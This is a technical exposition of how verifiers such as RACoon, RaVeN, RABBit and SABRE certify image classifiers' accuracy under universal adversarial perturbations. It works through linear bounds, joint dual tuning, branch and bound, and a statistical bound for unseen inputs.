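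Integer programs can take too long to solve to optimality, so users often set a time limit. If the solver stops early, its bound on the optimal value is still a valid certificate, but the objective value of the best solution it has found may not be.

Solvers for these programs use branch and bound. They first allow the binary variables to take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program that is easy to solve. Its minimum can only be lower than the true one, because every solution of the original program is still allowed. The solver then splits the problem into cases by fixing some of the variables at 0 or 1, and bounds each case in the same way. Throughout the search it keeps two numbers:

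- the value of the best solution found so far, which is the number of inputs certified at some particular δ;
- a proven lower bound, which no permitted δ can go below.

Only the proven lower bound is a certificate. Suppose the solver stops on a batch of 100 images with a best solution of 70 and a lower bound of 61.3. Reporting 70% would be unsound, because an unfinished case might contain a δ at which only 65 images stay certified. The correct certificate is 62%, since the number of certified images is a whole number no lower than 61.3.

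The best solution is still useful as an attack. If the user runs the network at that δ and it classifies 74 of the 100 images correctly, the true UAP accuracy is between 62% and 74%. The network can classify more than 70 correctly because a bound may be negative where the true margin is positive. Zeng and colleagues assume in their theory that the solver always finds the optimum. If it stops early, a user can use the proven lower bound instead, and the guarantees remain valid but weaker.

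The constants Mᵢⱼ strongly affect how good the lower bound is before the solver has finished. In a batch with ten copies of A and ten of B, again with slope 1, the true minimum is 10 of 20, because a perturbation that defeats every copy of A leaves every copy of B certified, and vice versa. If the t variables may be fractions, the solver can choose δ = 0.1, set t = 1 for each copy of B, and set t = 1 − 0.3/1.2 = 0.75 for each copy of A. This gives a value of 20 − 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the solver can certify 3 of 20 before any branching. If all the constants were set to a needlessly large 100, the value would be 0.03 and the solver could certify only 1 of 20.

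Branching closes the gap. If the solver fixes t = 1 for even one copy of A, δ must be at most −0.2, so every copy of B remains certified. If it fixes t = 0 for all ten copies of A, those inputs remain certified. At least 10 of the 20 inputs therefore remain certified in either case.

Stopping early can give a worse result than per-input certification if the fractional solution counts part of a safe input as lost. The verifier can prevent this by fixing tᵢⱼ = 0 wherever the bound's minimum is positive, so that every input that passes the per-input test contributes a full 1 to the lower bound from the start.

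### Bounds computed one run at a time

As shown earlier, changing the slope of the line for A's ReLU from 1 to 0 lowers the certificate for A and B from 1 of 2 to 0 of 2. The solver finds the exact optimum in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the choice of line.

Tuning α on A alone gives a worse slope for the batch. A's bound is α(δ + 0.5) − 0.3, and its minimum over −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1 is −0.3 − 0.5α, at δ = −1. A per-input verifier that tunes α to raise this minimum sets α = 0, and the joint certificate then fails. For the batch, A's bound can be arbitrarily low near δ = −1, because B is safe there. It needs to be positive only where B's bound fails, at δ ≥ 0.1, which holds for any slope above 1/2.

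Banerjee and Singh criticise the method for computing the linear bounds for each run in advance, without using the other runs or the property to be proved. They also criticise it for ignoring the relations between the runs' hidden layers, even though the runs share δ at the input.

Some of the resulting errors remain whatever slopes the verifier chooses. Take two other inputs, C and D, with |δ| ≤ 1 and the margins

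- C: ReLU(δ) − 0.3;
- D: 0.4 − ReLU(δ).

The network misclassifies C when δ ≤ 0.3 and D when δ ≥ 0.4, so no single perturbation makes it misclassify both, and the UAP accuracy is 1 of 2. The verifier uses the lower line αδ for C and the upper line (δ + 1)/2 for D. At δ = 0 the bounds are −0.3 and −0.1 for every α, so the certificate is 0 of 2.

In this example the ReLU receives the same value in both runs, so its two outputs must be equal, but the linear bounds do not enforce this. At δ = 0 they allow an output of 0 in C's run, on the lower line, and 0.5 in D's run, on the upper line. Adding a constraint that the outputs are equal would be enough to certify 1 of 2, because defeating both inputs would then require a single output that is at most 0.3 and at least 0.4, which is impossible. An exact encoding also gives the right answer because it computes the true output at every δ.

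## Refining the bounds of several inputs together

The integer program counts correctly for any linear bounds it receives, but a tool that tunes those bounds one input at a time may tune them for the wrong perturbations. Banerjee and Singh's verifier, RACoon, tunes the bounds of several inputs together. For a small group of inputs, it adjusts the ReLU slopes to prove that no single perturbation makes the network misclassify the whole group. It then passes the tuned bounds to an integer program like that of Zeng and colleagues.

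### A linear program for a common perturbation

A common perturbation for a group of inputs is a single permitted δ that makes the network misclassify every input in the group. Suppose for now that each of n inputs has only one rival class, and so has one margin and one linear bound aᵢ·δ + bᵢ. If, for every permitted δ, at least one of the n bounds is positive, the network always classifies at least one input correctly, and the group has no common perturbation.

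A verifier can check this condition with an ordinary linear program, which has no integer variables:

minimise t

subject to aᵢ·δ + bᵢ ≤ t for every input i in the group, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

At any given δ, the smallest t that satisfies the constraints is the largest of the n bounds. The solver looks for the δ that makes this largest bound as small as possible, so the optimum is

t* = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of maxᵢ (aᵢ·δ + bᵢ).

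If t* is positive, the group has no common perturbation. (Banerjee and Singh also accept t* = 0, because they count a tie between two classes as correct.) If t* is negative, all the bounds are negative at some δ, so the linear program cannot prove the claim, and neither can any other test that uses only these bounds.

A per-input verifier applies a weaker test. It minimises each bound separately and succeeds only if at least one minimum is positive, which means that the corresponding input is robust on its own.

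The linear program is easy to solve once the bounds are fixed, but its coefficients aᵢ and bᵢ depend on the slopes α of the lower lines under the ReLUs. The best slopes are the ones that make t* as large as possible. Finding them means maximising over α the result of a minimisation over δ, and a large network can have thousands of slopes. Banerjee and Singh remove the inner minimisation by replacing the program with its dual, for which they find an explicit formula.

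### The dual in closed form

Give each input a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, with weights that sum to 1. A weighted average never exceeds the largest of the numbers averaged, so at every δ

Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ·δ + bᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ (aᵢ·δ + bᵢ).

The left side is a single linear function of δ, with coefficients Σλᵢaᵢ and constant Σλᵢbᵢ. As with the bound for a single input, its minimum over the permitted perturbations has a simple formula:

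G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ‖₁.

In Banerjee and Singh's notation, Lᵢ denotes the coefficients and aᵢ the constant, so G = Σλᵢaᵢ − ε‖ΣλᵢLᵢ‖₁. Since the inequality holds at every δ, G ≤ t* for any choice of weights, and a positive G rules out a common perturbation.

The same formula comes out of the standard recipe for a dual, which attaches a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint and adds the constraints to the objective:

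t + Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ·δ + bᵢ − t) = (1 − Σᵢ λᵢ)t + Σᵢ λᵢ(aᵢ·δ + bᵢ).

The variable t can be any real number, so the minimum of this expression is −∞ unless the multipliers sum to 1. Minimising what remains over δ gives G. Linear programming theory also guarantees that the best weights make G equal to t*, so a verifier loses no precision by using G instead of the original program.

G can be much higher than the per-input minima because it averages the coefficients before taking absolute values. Suppose brightening a pixel raises one input's bound and lowers another's. The pixel's two coefficients have opposite signs, so they partly cancel in the average. A per-input verifier subtracts the pixel's full effect from both bounds, as if the attacker could darken it in one image and brighten it in the other.

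In the extreme case, two bounds have opposite coefficients, a and −a, and the same small constant, say 0.01. Each bound by itself can fall to 0.01 − ε‖a‖₁, which may be far below zero. With equal weights, the coefficients cancel and G = 0.01, however large a is.

The per-input test is the special case in which one input has all the weight, so the best G is never lower than the best per-input minimum. Banerjee and Singh also give a condition under which it is strictly higher. The condition is met if averaging the bound of the input with the highest minimum equally with another input's bound gives a higher minimum.

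The verifier can also adapt the formula to other limits on the perturbation. For example, if the attacker may use any δ of Euclidean length up to ε, the verifier replaces the sum of absolute values in G with the Euclidean length of Σλᵢaᵢ.

### Tuning slopes and weights by gradient ascent

With the slopes included, G is an explicit function of α and λ, and the verifier can maximise it by gradient ascent. The verifier repeatedly takes a small step in a direction that increases G. After each step, it moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back into that range and restores the conditions on the weights. RACoon takes 20 such steps for each group, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent.

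At the current slopes and weights, the weighted average is lowest at some perturbation δ̂. A small change in one of input i's slopes changes G by λᵢ times the resulting change in input i's bound at δ̂. In joint tuning, gradient ascent therefore raises all the bounds at δ̂, whereas separate tuning raises each bound at its own worst perturbation. The weights shift towards the inputs whose bounds are highest at δ̂, which moves δ̂.

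Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum of G instead of the largest possible value. The verifier may then miss a proof, but it cannot produce a false one, because any slopes between 0 and 1 give sound bounds and any non-negative weights that sum to 1 give an average no larger than the largest bound. The formula for G also minimises over δ exactly, so a positive G is a complete proof at whatever step it appears. If the verifier instead searched over δ for the lowest value and stopped early at a positive one, a worse δ might still exist.

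### The two-input example again

Input A has the margin ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.3 and input B has the margin 0.1 − δ, with |δ| ≤ 1. No single δ flips both predictions. The linear bound for A is α(δ + 0.5) − 0.3. B's margin is already linear, so it is its own bound.

As shown earlier, tuning A alone gives α = 0, which makes A's bound −0.3 everywhere. At δ = 1, B's bound is −0.9, so the linear program returns t* = −0.3 and the proof fails.

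Now tune the two together, starting from α = 0 with equal weights. The average of the bounds is −0.1 − δ/2, which is lowest at δ = 1, so G = −0.6. At δ = 1, A's bound is 1.5α − 0.3, and here increasing α raises it. With equal weights,

G = ½(0.5α − 0.3) + ½(0.1) − ½|α − 1| = 0.75α − 0.6.

G becomes positive once α exceeds 0.8 and reaches 0.15 at α = 1. The bounds are then δ + 0.2 and 0.1 − δ, which average 0.15 at every δ. No verifier could prove a higher value, because both true margins equal 0.15 at δ = −0.05.

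A verifier that fixed the slope at 1 would have found the same proof. So would one that followed Fukuda and colleagues, who set the slope to u/(u − l) so that the upper and lower lines are parallel. A's ReLU receives values from −0.5 to 1.5, so their rule gives a slope of 0.75, and with suitable weights G is about 0.09. The per-input optimiser does worse than either fixed slope because it improves A's bound at δ = −1, where B is safe anyway.

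### A test on four pairs of images

Banerjee and Singh compared joint and separate tuning on pairs of randomly chosen images. They used four convolutional networks with about 80,000 parameters each, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one network was trained adversarially and the other with DiffAI, a method meant to make networks easier to certify. The radii were 0.1 and 0.12 for MNIST, and 2/255 and 6/255 for CIFAR-10.

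With separate tuning, the larger of the two per-input minima stayed below zero for all four pairs, so a per-input verifier could not rule out a common perturbation. Joint tuning gave a positive G for all four pairs.

In this comparison, joint tuning both uses different lines and makes the two inputs share δ. To separate these effects, Banerjee and Singh put the separately tuned bounds into the linear program, which makes the inputs share δ but keeps the same lines. For the DiffAI network on MNIST, the value rose from −0.2 to −0.05. It stayed negative for all four pairs, so the proofs needed different lines as well as a shared δ. Four pairs are too few to show how often this happens.

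### Several rival classes

When inputs have several rival classes, a verifier can rule out a common perturbation only if its test succeeds for every way of choosing one rival per input. With ten classes and a group of four images, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 combinations, and each could need its own slopes and weights.

RACoon tunes for only one combination. For each input, it picks the rival class whose bound has the lowest minimum before tuning. It then uses the tuned slopes in the bounds for that input's other rivals. Those bounds are still sound, since any slope between 0 and 1 is allowed, but they may be loose because the slopes were tuned for a different margin.

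A positive G for one combination does not prove that every perturbation leaves at least one input in the group correctly classified. Suppose B also has a second rival, against which its margin is δ + 0.5. Its minimum against this rival is −0.5, higher than the −0.9 for the original rival, so RACoon would tune for the original rival and find G = 0.15 as before. But at δ = −0.8, A's margin and B's margin against the second rival are both −0.3, so the network misclassifies both inputs. RACoon avoids this error by taking its final result from the integer program, which includes every rival.

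### From small groups to the whole batch

A batch of k inputs has 2^k − 1 non-empty groups, which for k = 20 is more than a million. RACoon tunes bounds for only a few of them. Its algorithm has four steps:

1. Run a per-input verifier on every input. Count the inputs that it proves robust as certified, and remove them.
2. Score each remaining input by the lowest value that any of its bounds takes over the permitted perturbations. Pick the k₀ inputs whose scores are closest to zero, since these are the ones that the verifier came nearest to proving.
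3. Tune the bounds jointly for every group of up to k₁ of the picked inputs, including groups of one, and store the results.
4. Give all the bounds for the remaining inputs, tuned and untuned, to the integer program. Its minimum plus the number of inputs removed in step 1 is the certified count.

In their main experiments, Banerjee and Singh set k₀ = 6 and k₁ = 4, which gives 6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 56 groups. Each picked input belongs to 26 of them, so the integer program may receive 27 bounds on each of that input's margins, including the untuned one.

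The program can use all 27 bounds together because each holds at every permitted δ. An input counts as lost to a rival class only at perturbations where no bound on that margin is positive. For input A, the slopes 0 and 1 give the bounds −0.3 and δ + 0.2. The first is never positive, so it has no effect, and A counts as lost only when δ ≤ −0.2. Extra bounds add linear constraints to the program but no integer variables. Because the program always includes the untuned bounds, RACoon never certifies fewer inputs than the method of Zeng and colleagues does with the same bounding tool, as Banerjee and Singh prove.

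The integer program is necessary even when each input has only one rival. Suresh and colleagues point out that ruling out a common perturbation is a weaker result than solving the k-UAP problem. If four inputs have no common perturbation, then for any δ at least one of them is still classified correctly. Certified accuracy depends on how many inputs in the whole batch are classified correctly under the same δ, and the integer program computes this directly from the bounds.

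Banerjee and Singh also varied the number of picked inputs (k₀) and the maximum group size (k₁) on four MNIST networks, and k₀ mattered far more. On a small network with standard training, at ε = 0.1 and with groups of at most two, increasing k₀ from 2 to 7 raised the certified UAP accuracy from 26.5% to 34.5%. Allowing groups of up to four left the accuracy at 34.5% and increased the time from 5.06 to 8.15 seconds. Groups of three and four added no more than one percentage point on any of the four networks, so pairs seem to capture nearly all the benefit of joint tuning. However, part of the gain from a larger k₀ comes from ordinary per-input tuning, because inputs that RACoon doesn't pick keep their untuned bounds.

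To isolate the effect of joint tuning, Banerjee and Singh also ran the integer program on 14 networks, once with separately tuned bounds and once with RACoon's jointly tuned bounds. Joint tuning increased certified accuracy by 0 to 13 percentage points, with a median of 3.5. Separate tuning was never worse than no tuning in these tests, so the failure in the example with A and B may be uncommon when the integer program is run afterwards.

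The tuning takes time, but RACoon can still be the faster method on large batches. For the small MNIST network with standard training, it took 5.21 seconds on 20 images and 4.16 seconds on 50. Zeng and colleagues' method took about half as long as RACoon on 20 images but more than seven times as long on 50. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2.5 million parameters, where the integer program was a smaller part of the computation, RACoon was slower even with 25 images, taking 21.92 seconds compared with 13.42 for Zeng and colleagues' method.

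### Tracking differences between runs

Joint tuning cannot help with the earlier inputs C and D, whose margins are ReLU(δ) − 0.3 and 0.4 − ReLU(δ). At δ = 0, both bounds are negative for any slope, so G cannot be positive. RACoon, like the method of Zeng and colleagues, approximates the hidden layers of each run separately, so it cannot use the fact that the ReLU's output is the same in both runs.

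According to Suresh and colleagues, RaVeN, an earlier verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, does track linear relationships between the outputs of the different runs at every layer, including the hidden ones. Fukuda and colleagues explain that, for two runs, the verifier computes an interval for each unit in each run and another for the difference between the unit's values in the two runs.

The calculation starts with the difference between two inputs. In Fukuda and colleagues' problem, the inputs can be any two nearby points, so each coordinate of their difference lies between −ε and ε. A universal perturbation adds the same δ to both inputs, so their difference is known exactly: (x₁ + δ) − (x₂ + δ) = x₁ − x₂. The linear part of a layer multiplies this difference by the layer's weights, and the biases cancel.

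At a ReLU, let d be the difference between the values that enter it in the two runs, and d′ the difference between its outputs. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart, so d′ always lies between 0 and d. If d can range from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the verifier encloses d′ between two lines:

l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ d′ ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

Information about the unit's state can tighten the bounds on d′. If the unit is inactive in both runs, d′ is 0, and if it is active in both, d′ equals d.

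For example, suppose a ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1 in each run, and the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. If both inputs are 0, bounding each run separately with a lower line of slope 0 allows an output of 0 in one run and 0.5 in the other. The lines for the difference allow the outputs to differ by at most 0.05 when d = 0, and by at most 0.1 for any d. For C and D, d is 0, so d′ is also 0, which completes the proof.

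Suresh and colleagues note that tracking all these relationships can take a lot of computation. Twenty inputs form 190 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. For a batch of 20, tracking the difference for every pair at each of 3,000 units would involve 570,000 differences.

Fukuda and colleagues report RaVeN's run times on single pairs of inputs, testing whether two nearby inputs can produce scores that differ by more than a set amount. On a convolutional MNIST network with 9,518 neurons, RaVeN took about 57 seconds on average, or 9.56% of the ten-minute limit. It settled 115 of 817 problems across five benchmarks. These problems allow any pair of nearby inputs within a region, whereas universal perturbations fix the difference between the inputs, so the results are weak evidence of how well RaVeN would handle universal perturbations.

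Suresh and colleagues describe RACoon as more scalable than RaVeN and equally precise. The two cannot be equally precise for every pair of inputs, because tracking the difference proves the claim for C and D, but no choice of slopes proves it. They may still be equally precise on average for the batches and networks that people verify in practice.

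## Branch and bound across several inputs

Joint tuning finds better lines for a group of inputs, but it still replaces every uncertain ReLU with a pair of straight lines. For inputs C and D, no choice of lines is good enough. Branch and bound removes the error these lines introduce by dividing the problem into cases in which particular ReLUs are linear. RABBit, the verifier of Suresh and colleagues, does this for several inputs at once, starting from RACoon.

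### What a split removes

When a ReLU's input z can lie anywhere from l to u, with l < 0 < u, the upper line is furthest from the true output at z = 0, where it is too high by −lu/(u − l). For the interval from −1 to 1, this error is 0.5. To split on the unit, the verifier considers z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. The output is exactly z in the first case and 0 in the second, so neither case needs the lines. If the verifier proves a property in both cases, the property holds for every permitted perturbation. If it cannot prove the property in one of the cases, it splits that case again on another unit.

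Each case covers only some of the permitted perturbations, but the formula b − ε‖a‖₁ minimises a linear bound over all of them, including those outside the case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this with a multiplier β ≥ 0. In the case z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from the bound. This can only lower the bound inside the case, so it remains valid there. Outside the case z is negative, so subtracting βz raises the bound, and those perturbations are less likely to determine the minimum. In the case z ≤ 0, it adds βz instead.

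The multiplier only changes the coefficient of z as the verifier pushes the lines back through the network, so the formula for the minimum still applies, and gradient ascent can tune β together with the slopes α. Older methods solved a linear program for every case. Wang and colleagues report that their method, which runs on graphics processors, was up to a thousand times faster than these on a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems.

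The verifier can also use multipliers to detect cases that contain no perturbation. Suppose two splits require δ − 0.5 ≥ 0 and −δ ≥ 0, which is impossible. The left-hand sides sum to −0.5. If both constraints have the same multiplier β, the verifier subtracts β times this sum, which adds 0.5β to the bound for every δ. The bound grows without limit as β increases, so the verifier can discard the case.

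### The small examples with a split

Inputs A and B have the margins ReLU(δ + 0.5) − 0.3 and 0.1 − δ, with |δ| ≤ 1. With slope 0 for A's ReLU, both bounds are negative at δ = 1, so the verifier cannot rule out a common perturbation. Splitting A's ReLU gives two cases:

- **δ ≥ −0.5.** A's margin is exactly δ + 0.2. Its average with B's margin is 0.15 at every δ.
- **δ ≤ −0.5.** A's margin is exactly −0.3, and the verifier adds β(δ + 0.5). With β = 1, A's bound becomes δ + 0.2, and the average is again 0.15.

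Both averages are positive, so A and B have no common perturbation. Without the multiplier, the case δ ≤ −0.5 would fail just as the original problem did, because the formula would still include δ = 1.

A better slope would have proved this without a split. Inputs C and D, with margins ReLU(δ) − 0.3 and 0.4 − ReLU(δ), cannot be handled by any choice of slope, but splitting D's ReLU once is enough to complete the proof. When δ ≤ 0, D's margin is 0.4. When δ ≥ 0, D's margin is 0.4 − δ, and the lower line with slope 1 bounds C's margin below by δ − 0.3. The average of these two expressions is 0.05, which is positive, so the proof succeeds.

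The choice of unit affects how many splits the verifier needs. If it splits C's ReLU and leaves D's lines unchanged, C's margin at δ = 0 is −0.3 and D's bound is −0.1, so the verifier has to split again.

### Strong bounding

Strong bounding, one of the two algorithms in Suresh and colleagues' RABBit, tests whether a group of n inputs has a common perturbation. RABBit sets up n copies of the network, one per input, and treats them as a single large network, so that a case can combine splits from different copies. It scores each possible split by estimating how much it would improve the bound, then splits on the units with the highest scores.

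In every case, RABBit computes the joint dual bound from RACoon with the new multipliers included:

G = Σᵢ λᵢbᵢ(αᵢ, βᵢ) − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ(αᵢ, βᵢ)‖₁.

It tunes the slopes, multipliers and weights with 20 steps of gradient ascent. If G is at least zero in every case, the group has no common perturbation. As with RACoon, poor tuning cannot produce a false proof.

The paper's proof gives each input only one margin, and the paper does not explain how RABBit covers every combination of rival classes. A verifier could cover them by adding units that compute each input's smallest margin, using min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q). This gap matters more for RABBit than for RACoon because RACoon passes only tuned bounds to its integer program, while RABBit also passes the conclusion that a group of inputs has no common perturbation.

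Strong bounding takes much more computation as the number of inputs, n, grows. If RABBit divides each input's problem into p cases, there are pⁿ combinations, so with time for m combinations, it can divide each input's problem into only about m^(1/n) cases. Suresh and colleagues compare this with branching on each input separately, which allows m/n cases per input. The table shows both numbers for m = 4,096.

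| Inputs in the group | Cases per input, branching jointly | Cases per input, branching separately |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 16 | 1,365 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 4 | 683 |

For four inputs, the difference is three splits per input versus ten. This comparison assumes that RABBit spreads its splits evenly, but it doesn't have to. C and D needed only one split, in one copy. On the other hand, the comparison counts a joint case as no more work than a separate one, although a joint case involves n copies of the network.

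Ruling out common perturbations is also weaker than bounding UAP accuracy, so RABBit still needs linear bounds for an integer program. Strong bounding produces different linear bounds for each case, and Suresh and colleagues consider it infeasible to combine them all in one program.

### Strong branching

The other algorithm, strong branching, works on one input at a time and produces bounds that the integer program can use. It starts from linear bounds that RACoon has tuned jointly, keeps their coefficients fixed, and uses branch and bound to raise only the constant term, which moves each bound closer to the margin.

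Let â be the fixed coefficients. In each case, the verifier has a bound a(α, β)·δ + b(α, β) on the margin. The difference between the margin and â·δ is then at least

b(α, β) − ε‖a(α, β) − â‖₁,

which RABBit maximises over α and β. The smallest of these values over all the cases is the new constant b*, and â·δ + b* lies below the margin for every permitted δ. However many cases RABBit examines, the result is still one linear bound.

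For the earlier margin 0.6 − ReLU(δ) + ReLU(2δ − 1), the best bound without splitting was the constant −0.15, so its coefficient on δ is 0. Strong branching with the split at δ = 0 raises the constant from −0.15 to 0.1, which proves the input robust on its own.

The coefficients have to be right from the start. With slope 0, A's bound is −0.3, and strong branching cannot raise it because A's true margin is −0.3 for δ ≤ −0.5. RABBit therefore takes the coefficients from RACoon's joint tuning, which accounts for the other inputs.

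For C and D, strong branching fails for any choice of coefficients. D's margin is 0.4 at δ = −1 and −0.6 at δ = 1, so any linear lower bound on it is at most −0.1 at δ = 0. C's margin is −0.3 at δ = 0, so both lower bounds are negative there, and linear bounds cannot show that at least one of C and D is classified correctly at every δ. Strong bounding avoids this limit because it can use a different bound in each case.

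### Combining the results in one integer program

RABBit runs in the following order:

1. Run RACoon on the batch and set aside the inputs that are robust on their own.
2. Pick the inputs that came closest to a proof, up to 10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for MNIST. Apply strong branching to each one, and set aside any that it proves robust.
3. After each input, solve an integer program with the improved bounds and keep the best certificate so far.
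4. Pick again from the inputs that remain. Until time runs out, apply strong bounding to groups of them, starting with the groups for which RACoon's joint bound was highest.
5. Whenever a group turns out to have no common perturbation, add this fact to the integer program and solve it again.

The program has a binary variable zᵢ for each remaining input. A positive linear bound at δ forces zᵢ = 1. For every group S that strong bounding has dealt with, there is the constraint

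Σ zᵢ ≥ 1, summed over the inputs i in S.

The solver minimises the sum of all the zᵢ over the permitted δ. Each minimum is a valid certificate, so RABBit can stop at any time and report the highest one found so far.

The four inputs A, B, C and D show why both sources of information help. With slope 1 for A and C, the linear bounds are δ + 0.2, 0.1 − δ, δ − 0.3 and −0.1 − δ/2. At δ = 0.2 only A's bound is positive, so the linear bounds alone certify 1 of 4. The constraint z_C + z_D ≥ 1 guarantees that at least one of C and D is also correct, which raises the certificate to 2 of 4. This is the true UAP accuracy, since the network misclassifies B and C at δ = 0.2.

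### Completeness

Suresh and colleagues describe RABBit as sound but incomplete, but its basic steps could form a complete method. After a verifier has split on every uncertain ReLU in every copy, the margins and the split constraints are linear in δ, so an exact solver can solve each case. The verifier could then determine whether a common perturbation exists for any given group.

If it did this for every group in the batch, the integer program would give the exact UAP accuracy. The inputs with zᵢ = 0 in the program's solution must have a common perturbation that makes the network misclassify all of them, because otherwise the program would contain a constraint requiring at least one of their zᵢ to be 1.

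RABBit falls short of this even without a time limit, because it only tests groups drawn from the 10 or 24 inputs it has picked. Gradient ascent may also miss the best multipliers. Running time is another obstacle, since 10 inputs form 1,023 groups, 24 inputs form almost 17 million, and each group may need an exponential number of cases.

### Ablations and running times

Suresh and colleagues tested RABBit on nine networks, using ten batches of 50 images for each. They allowed 50 minutes per batch and ten minutes per integer program. RABBit certified 0.6 to 4.8 percentage points more than the best earlier verifier.

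They also ran each algorithm without the other. Strong bounding certified more on five networks and strong branching on two, with two ties. Using both certified only 0.2 to 1.6 points more than the better one alone, so the algorithms apparently prove much the same things within the time limit.

Another test measured how much strong bounding raises the joint bound that RACoon computes without splits. The average improvement was 108.7% on a CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI, and between 40.8% and 77.9% on three other networks. Assuming the percentages are relative to the size of a negative starting bound, a 100% improvement raises the bound to zero, so on those three networks splitting typically brought the bound closer to a proof without completing it.

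α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on the method of Wang and colleagues, runs branch and bound on each input separately. On three CIFAR-10 networks, RABBit was ahead of α,β-CROWN at every point in the run, so RABBit's lead doesn't depend on the choice of time limit.

RABBit's results depend heavily on the quality of α,β-CROWN, the per-input verifier it is built on. *RABBit*, an earlier anonymous draft of the paper, reports 61.6% for RABBit on an MNIST network trained with Xu and Singh's method CITRUS, compared with 74.6% in the final version. The final version allowed more time for each integer program and picked 24 inputs instead of 20. Neither change could have affected α,β-CROWN, yet its own result on this network rose slightly more than RABBit's, from 59.4% to 73.0%, so most of RABBit's improvement probably came from better per-input branch and bound.

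The published running times are for top-2 accuracy, which counts an input as correct if the true class has one of the two highest scores. RABBit took 24.27 seconds on average for a CIFAR-10 network and 13.43 for an MNIST network, while RACoon took 4.87 and 1.42 seconds. Most of the extra time goes into branching itself, since α,β-CROWN, which also branches, took 20.47 and 11.03 seconds.

### Splitting on differences between runs

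Fukuda and colleagues argue that RABBit splits on the wrong quantity. Like RaVeN, their verifier, SABRE, tracks the difference d between a ReLU's inputs in two runs. SABRE splits on the sign of d. RABBit is the only other relational verifier they know of that uses branch and bound.

When d can have either sign, RaVeN's two lines for the output difference d′ allow impossible combinations, such as a non-zero d′ at d = 0. Splitting on the sign of d removes them. If d ranges from −u to u, splitting halves the area of the permitted region in the plane of d and d′. In the paper's tiny example network, splitting on a single ReLU limits the output difference to between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a difference limits it to between −0.067 and 0.15.

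Unlike an ordinary ReLU split, splitting on the difference d does not make the unit exact. Even when d is known to be positive, d′ can be anywhere from 0 to d, depending on whether the unit is active in each run. SABRE therefore remains incomplete even after splitting on every difference, and Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete.

They tested SABRE on the same 817 global robustness problems they gave to RaVeN, which concern pairs of nearby inputs. RABBit does not handle global robustness, so they wrote two substitutes that split on single ReLUs, one modelled on RABBit's splitting rule. The table gives the number of problems solved beyond the 115 that RaVeN solves without splitting.

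| Benchmark | SABRE | Better of the two substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 33 | 24 |

SABRE solved fewer CIFAR-10 problems overall than the substitutes because of its results at the smallest distance between inputs, 1/256, where it solved 5 and each substitute solved 16. At 3/256, it solved 8 and each substitute solved 4. Fukuda and colleagues conclude that splitting on differences helps less when the differences have narrow ranges.

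For universal perturbations, the ranges are even narrower. Both inputs receive the same δ, so the difference between them is fixed, as are the differences entering the first layer's ReLUs. The signs of these differences are therefore already known, and there is no need to split on them.

An ordinary split can still help there. Suppose a first-layer ReLU receives δ in one run and δ + 0.5 in the other, with |δ| ≤ 1. The inputs always differ by 0.5, but the outputs may differ by anything from 0 to 0.5. If the verifier splits on the ReLU in the first run, then in the δ ≥ 0 branch the ReLU is active in both runs and the outputs differ by exactly 0.5.

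In deeper layers the differences vary with δ, and some may change sign. But two unrelated images usually differ by much more than ε, so many of these differences probably keep the same sign for every allowed δ. SABRE's advantage may therefore be much smaller for universal perturbations, though only an experiment could confirm this.

Tracking differences can help even when the verifier doesn't split on them. It proves the claim about C and D without any splits. On five networks with batches of five images, Suresh and colleagues found that RaVeN certified up to 3 points more than RACoon. RABBit, which splits but does not track differences, certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN. For universal perturbations, splitting on single ReLUs has so far brought a larger gain than tracking differences. A verifier could also do both, but Fukuda and colleagues leave open how it should choose between splitting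 on a ReLU and splitting on a difference.

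## From a certified batch to unseen inputs

A certificate for 100 images bounds the errors on only those 100 images. A user usually cares about inputs the network has not yet received. An attacker may add one perturbation to all of them, and the accuracy that matters is then an average over the whole input distribution.

Let U(δ) be the probability that the network classifies x + δ correctly for a random input x. The population UAP accuracy is the minimum of U(δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Nobody can compute it directly because the input distribution is known only through samples, but Zeng and colleagues show how to bound it using the certificate for a random batch.

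### A lower bound with a stated confidence

Draw n inputs independently at random, and let C be the certified UAP accuracy of this batch. Choose an acceptable failure probability ξ, such as 0.1. By Theorem 2 of Zeng and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − ξ,

U(δ) ≥ C − t*(ξ, n) for every permitted δ,

where t* is the positive solution t of

(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

The probability is over the draw of the batch. With ξ = 0.1, at most one batch in ten gives a false bound. A true bound holds for all permitted perturbations at once, including one an attacker chooses after studying the batch.

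The proof is short if it uses the network's true answers instead of its linear bounds:

1. Let δ* be a perturbation that minimises U. It depends on the network and the distribution, but not on the batch.
2. Let S be the share of the batch that the network classifies correctly under δ*. Each input contributes 1 or 0, independently of the others, and the expected value of S is U(δ*).
3. By Bennett's inequality, S exceeds U(δ*) by more than t with probability at most exp(−(n/4)[(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t]). Setting this equal to ξ gives the equation for t*. So with probability at least 1 − ξ, U(δ*) ≥ S − t*.
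4. Since δ* is a permitted perturbation, the batch's UAP accuracy is at most S. The certificate is a lower bound on that accuracy, so C ≤ S.
5. For every permitted δ, therefore, U(δ) ≥ U(δ*) ≥ S − t* ≥ C − t*.

The factor 4 comes from the variance of a variable that is either 0 or 1, which is at most 1/4. Bennett's inequality uses the variance, and substituting this maximum can only weaken the bound.

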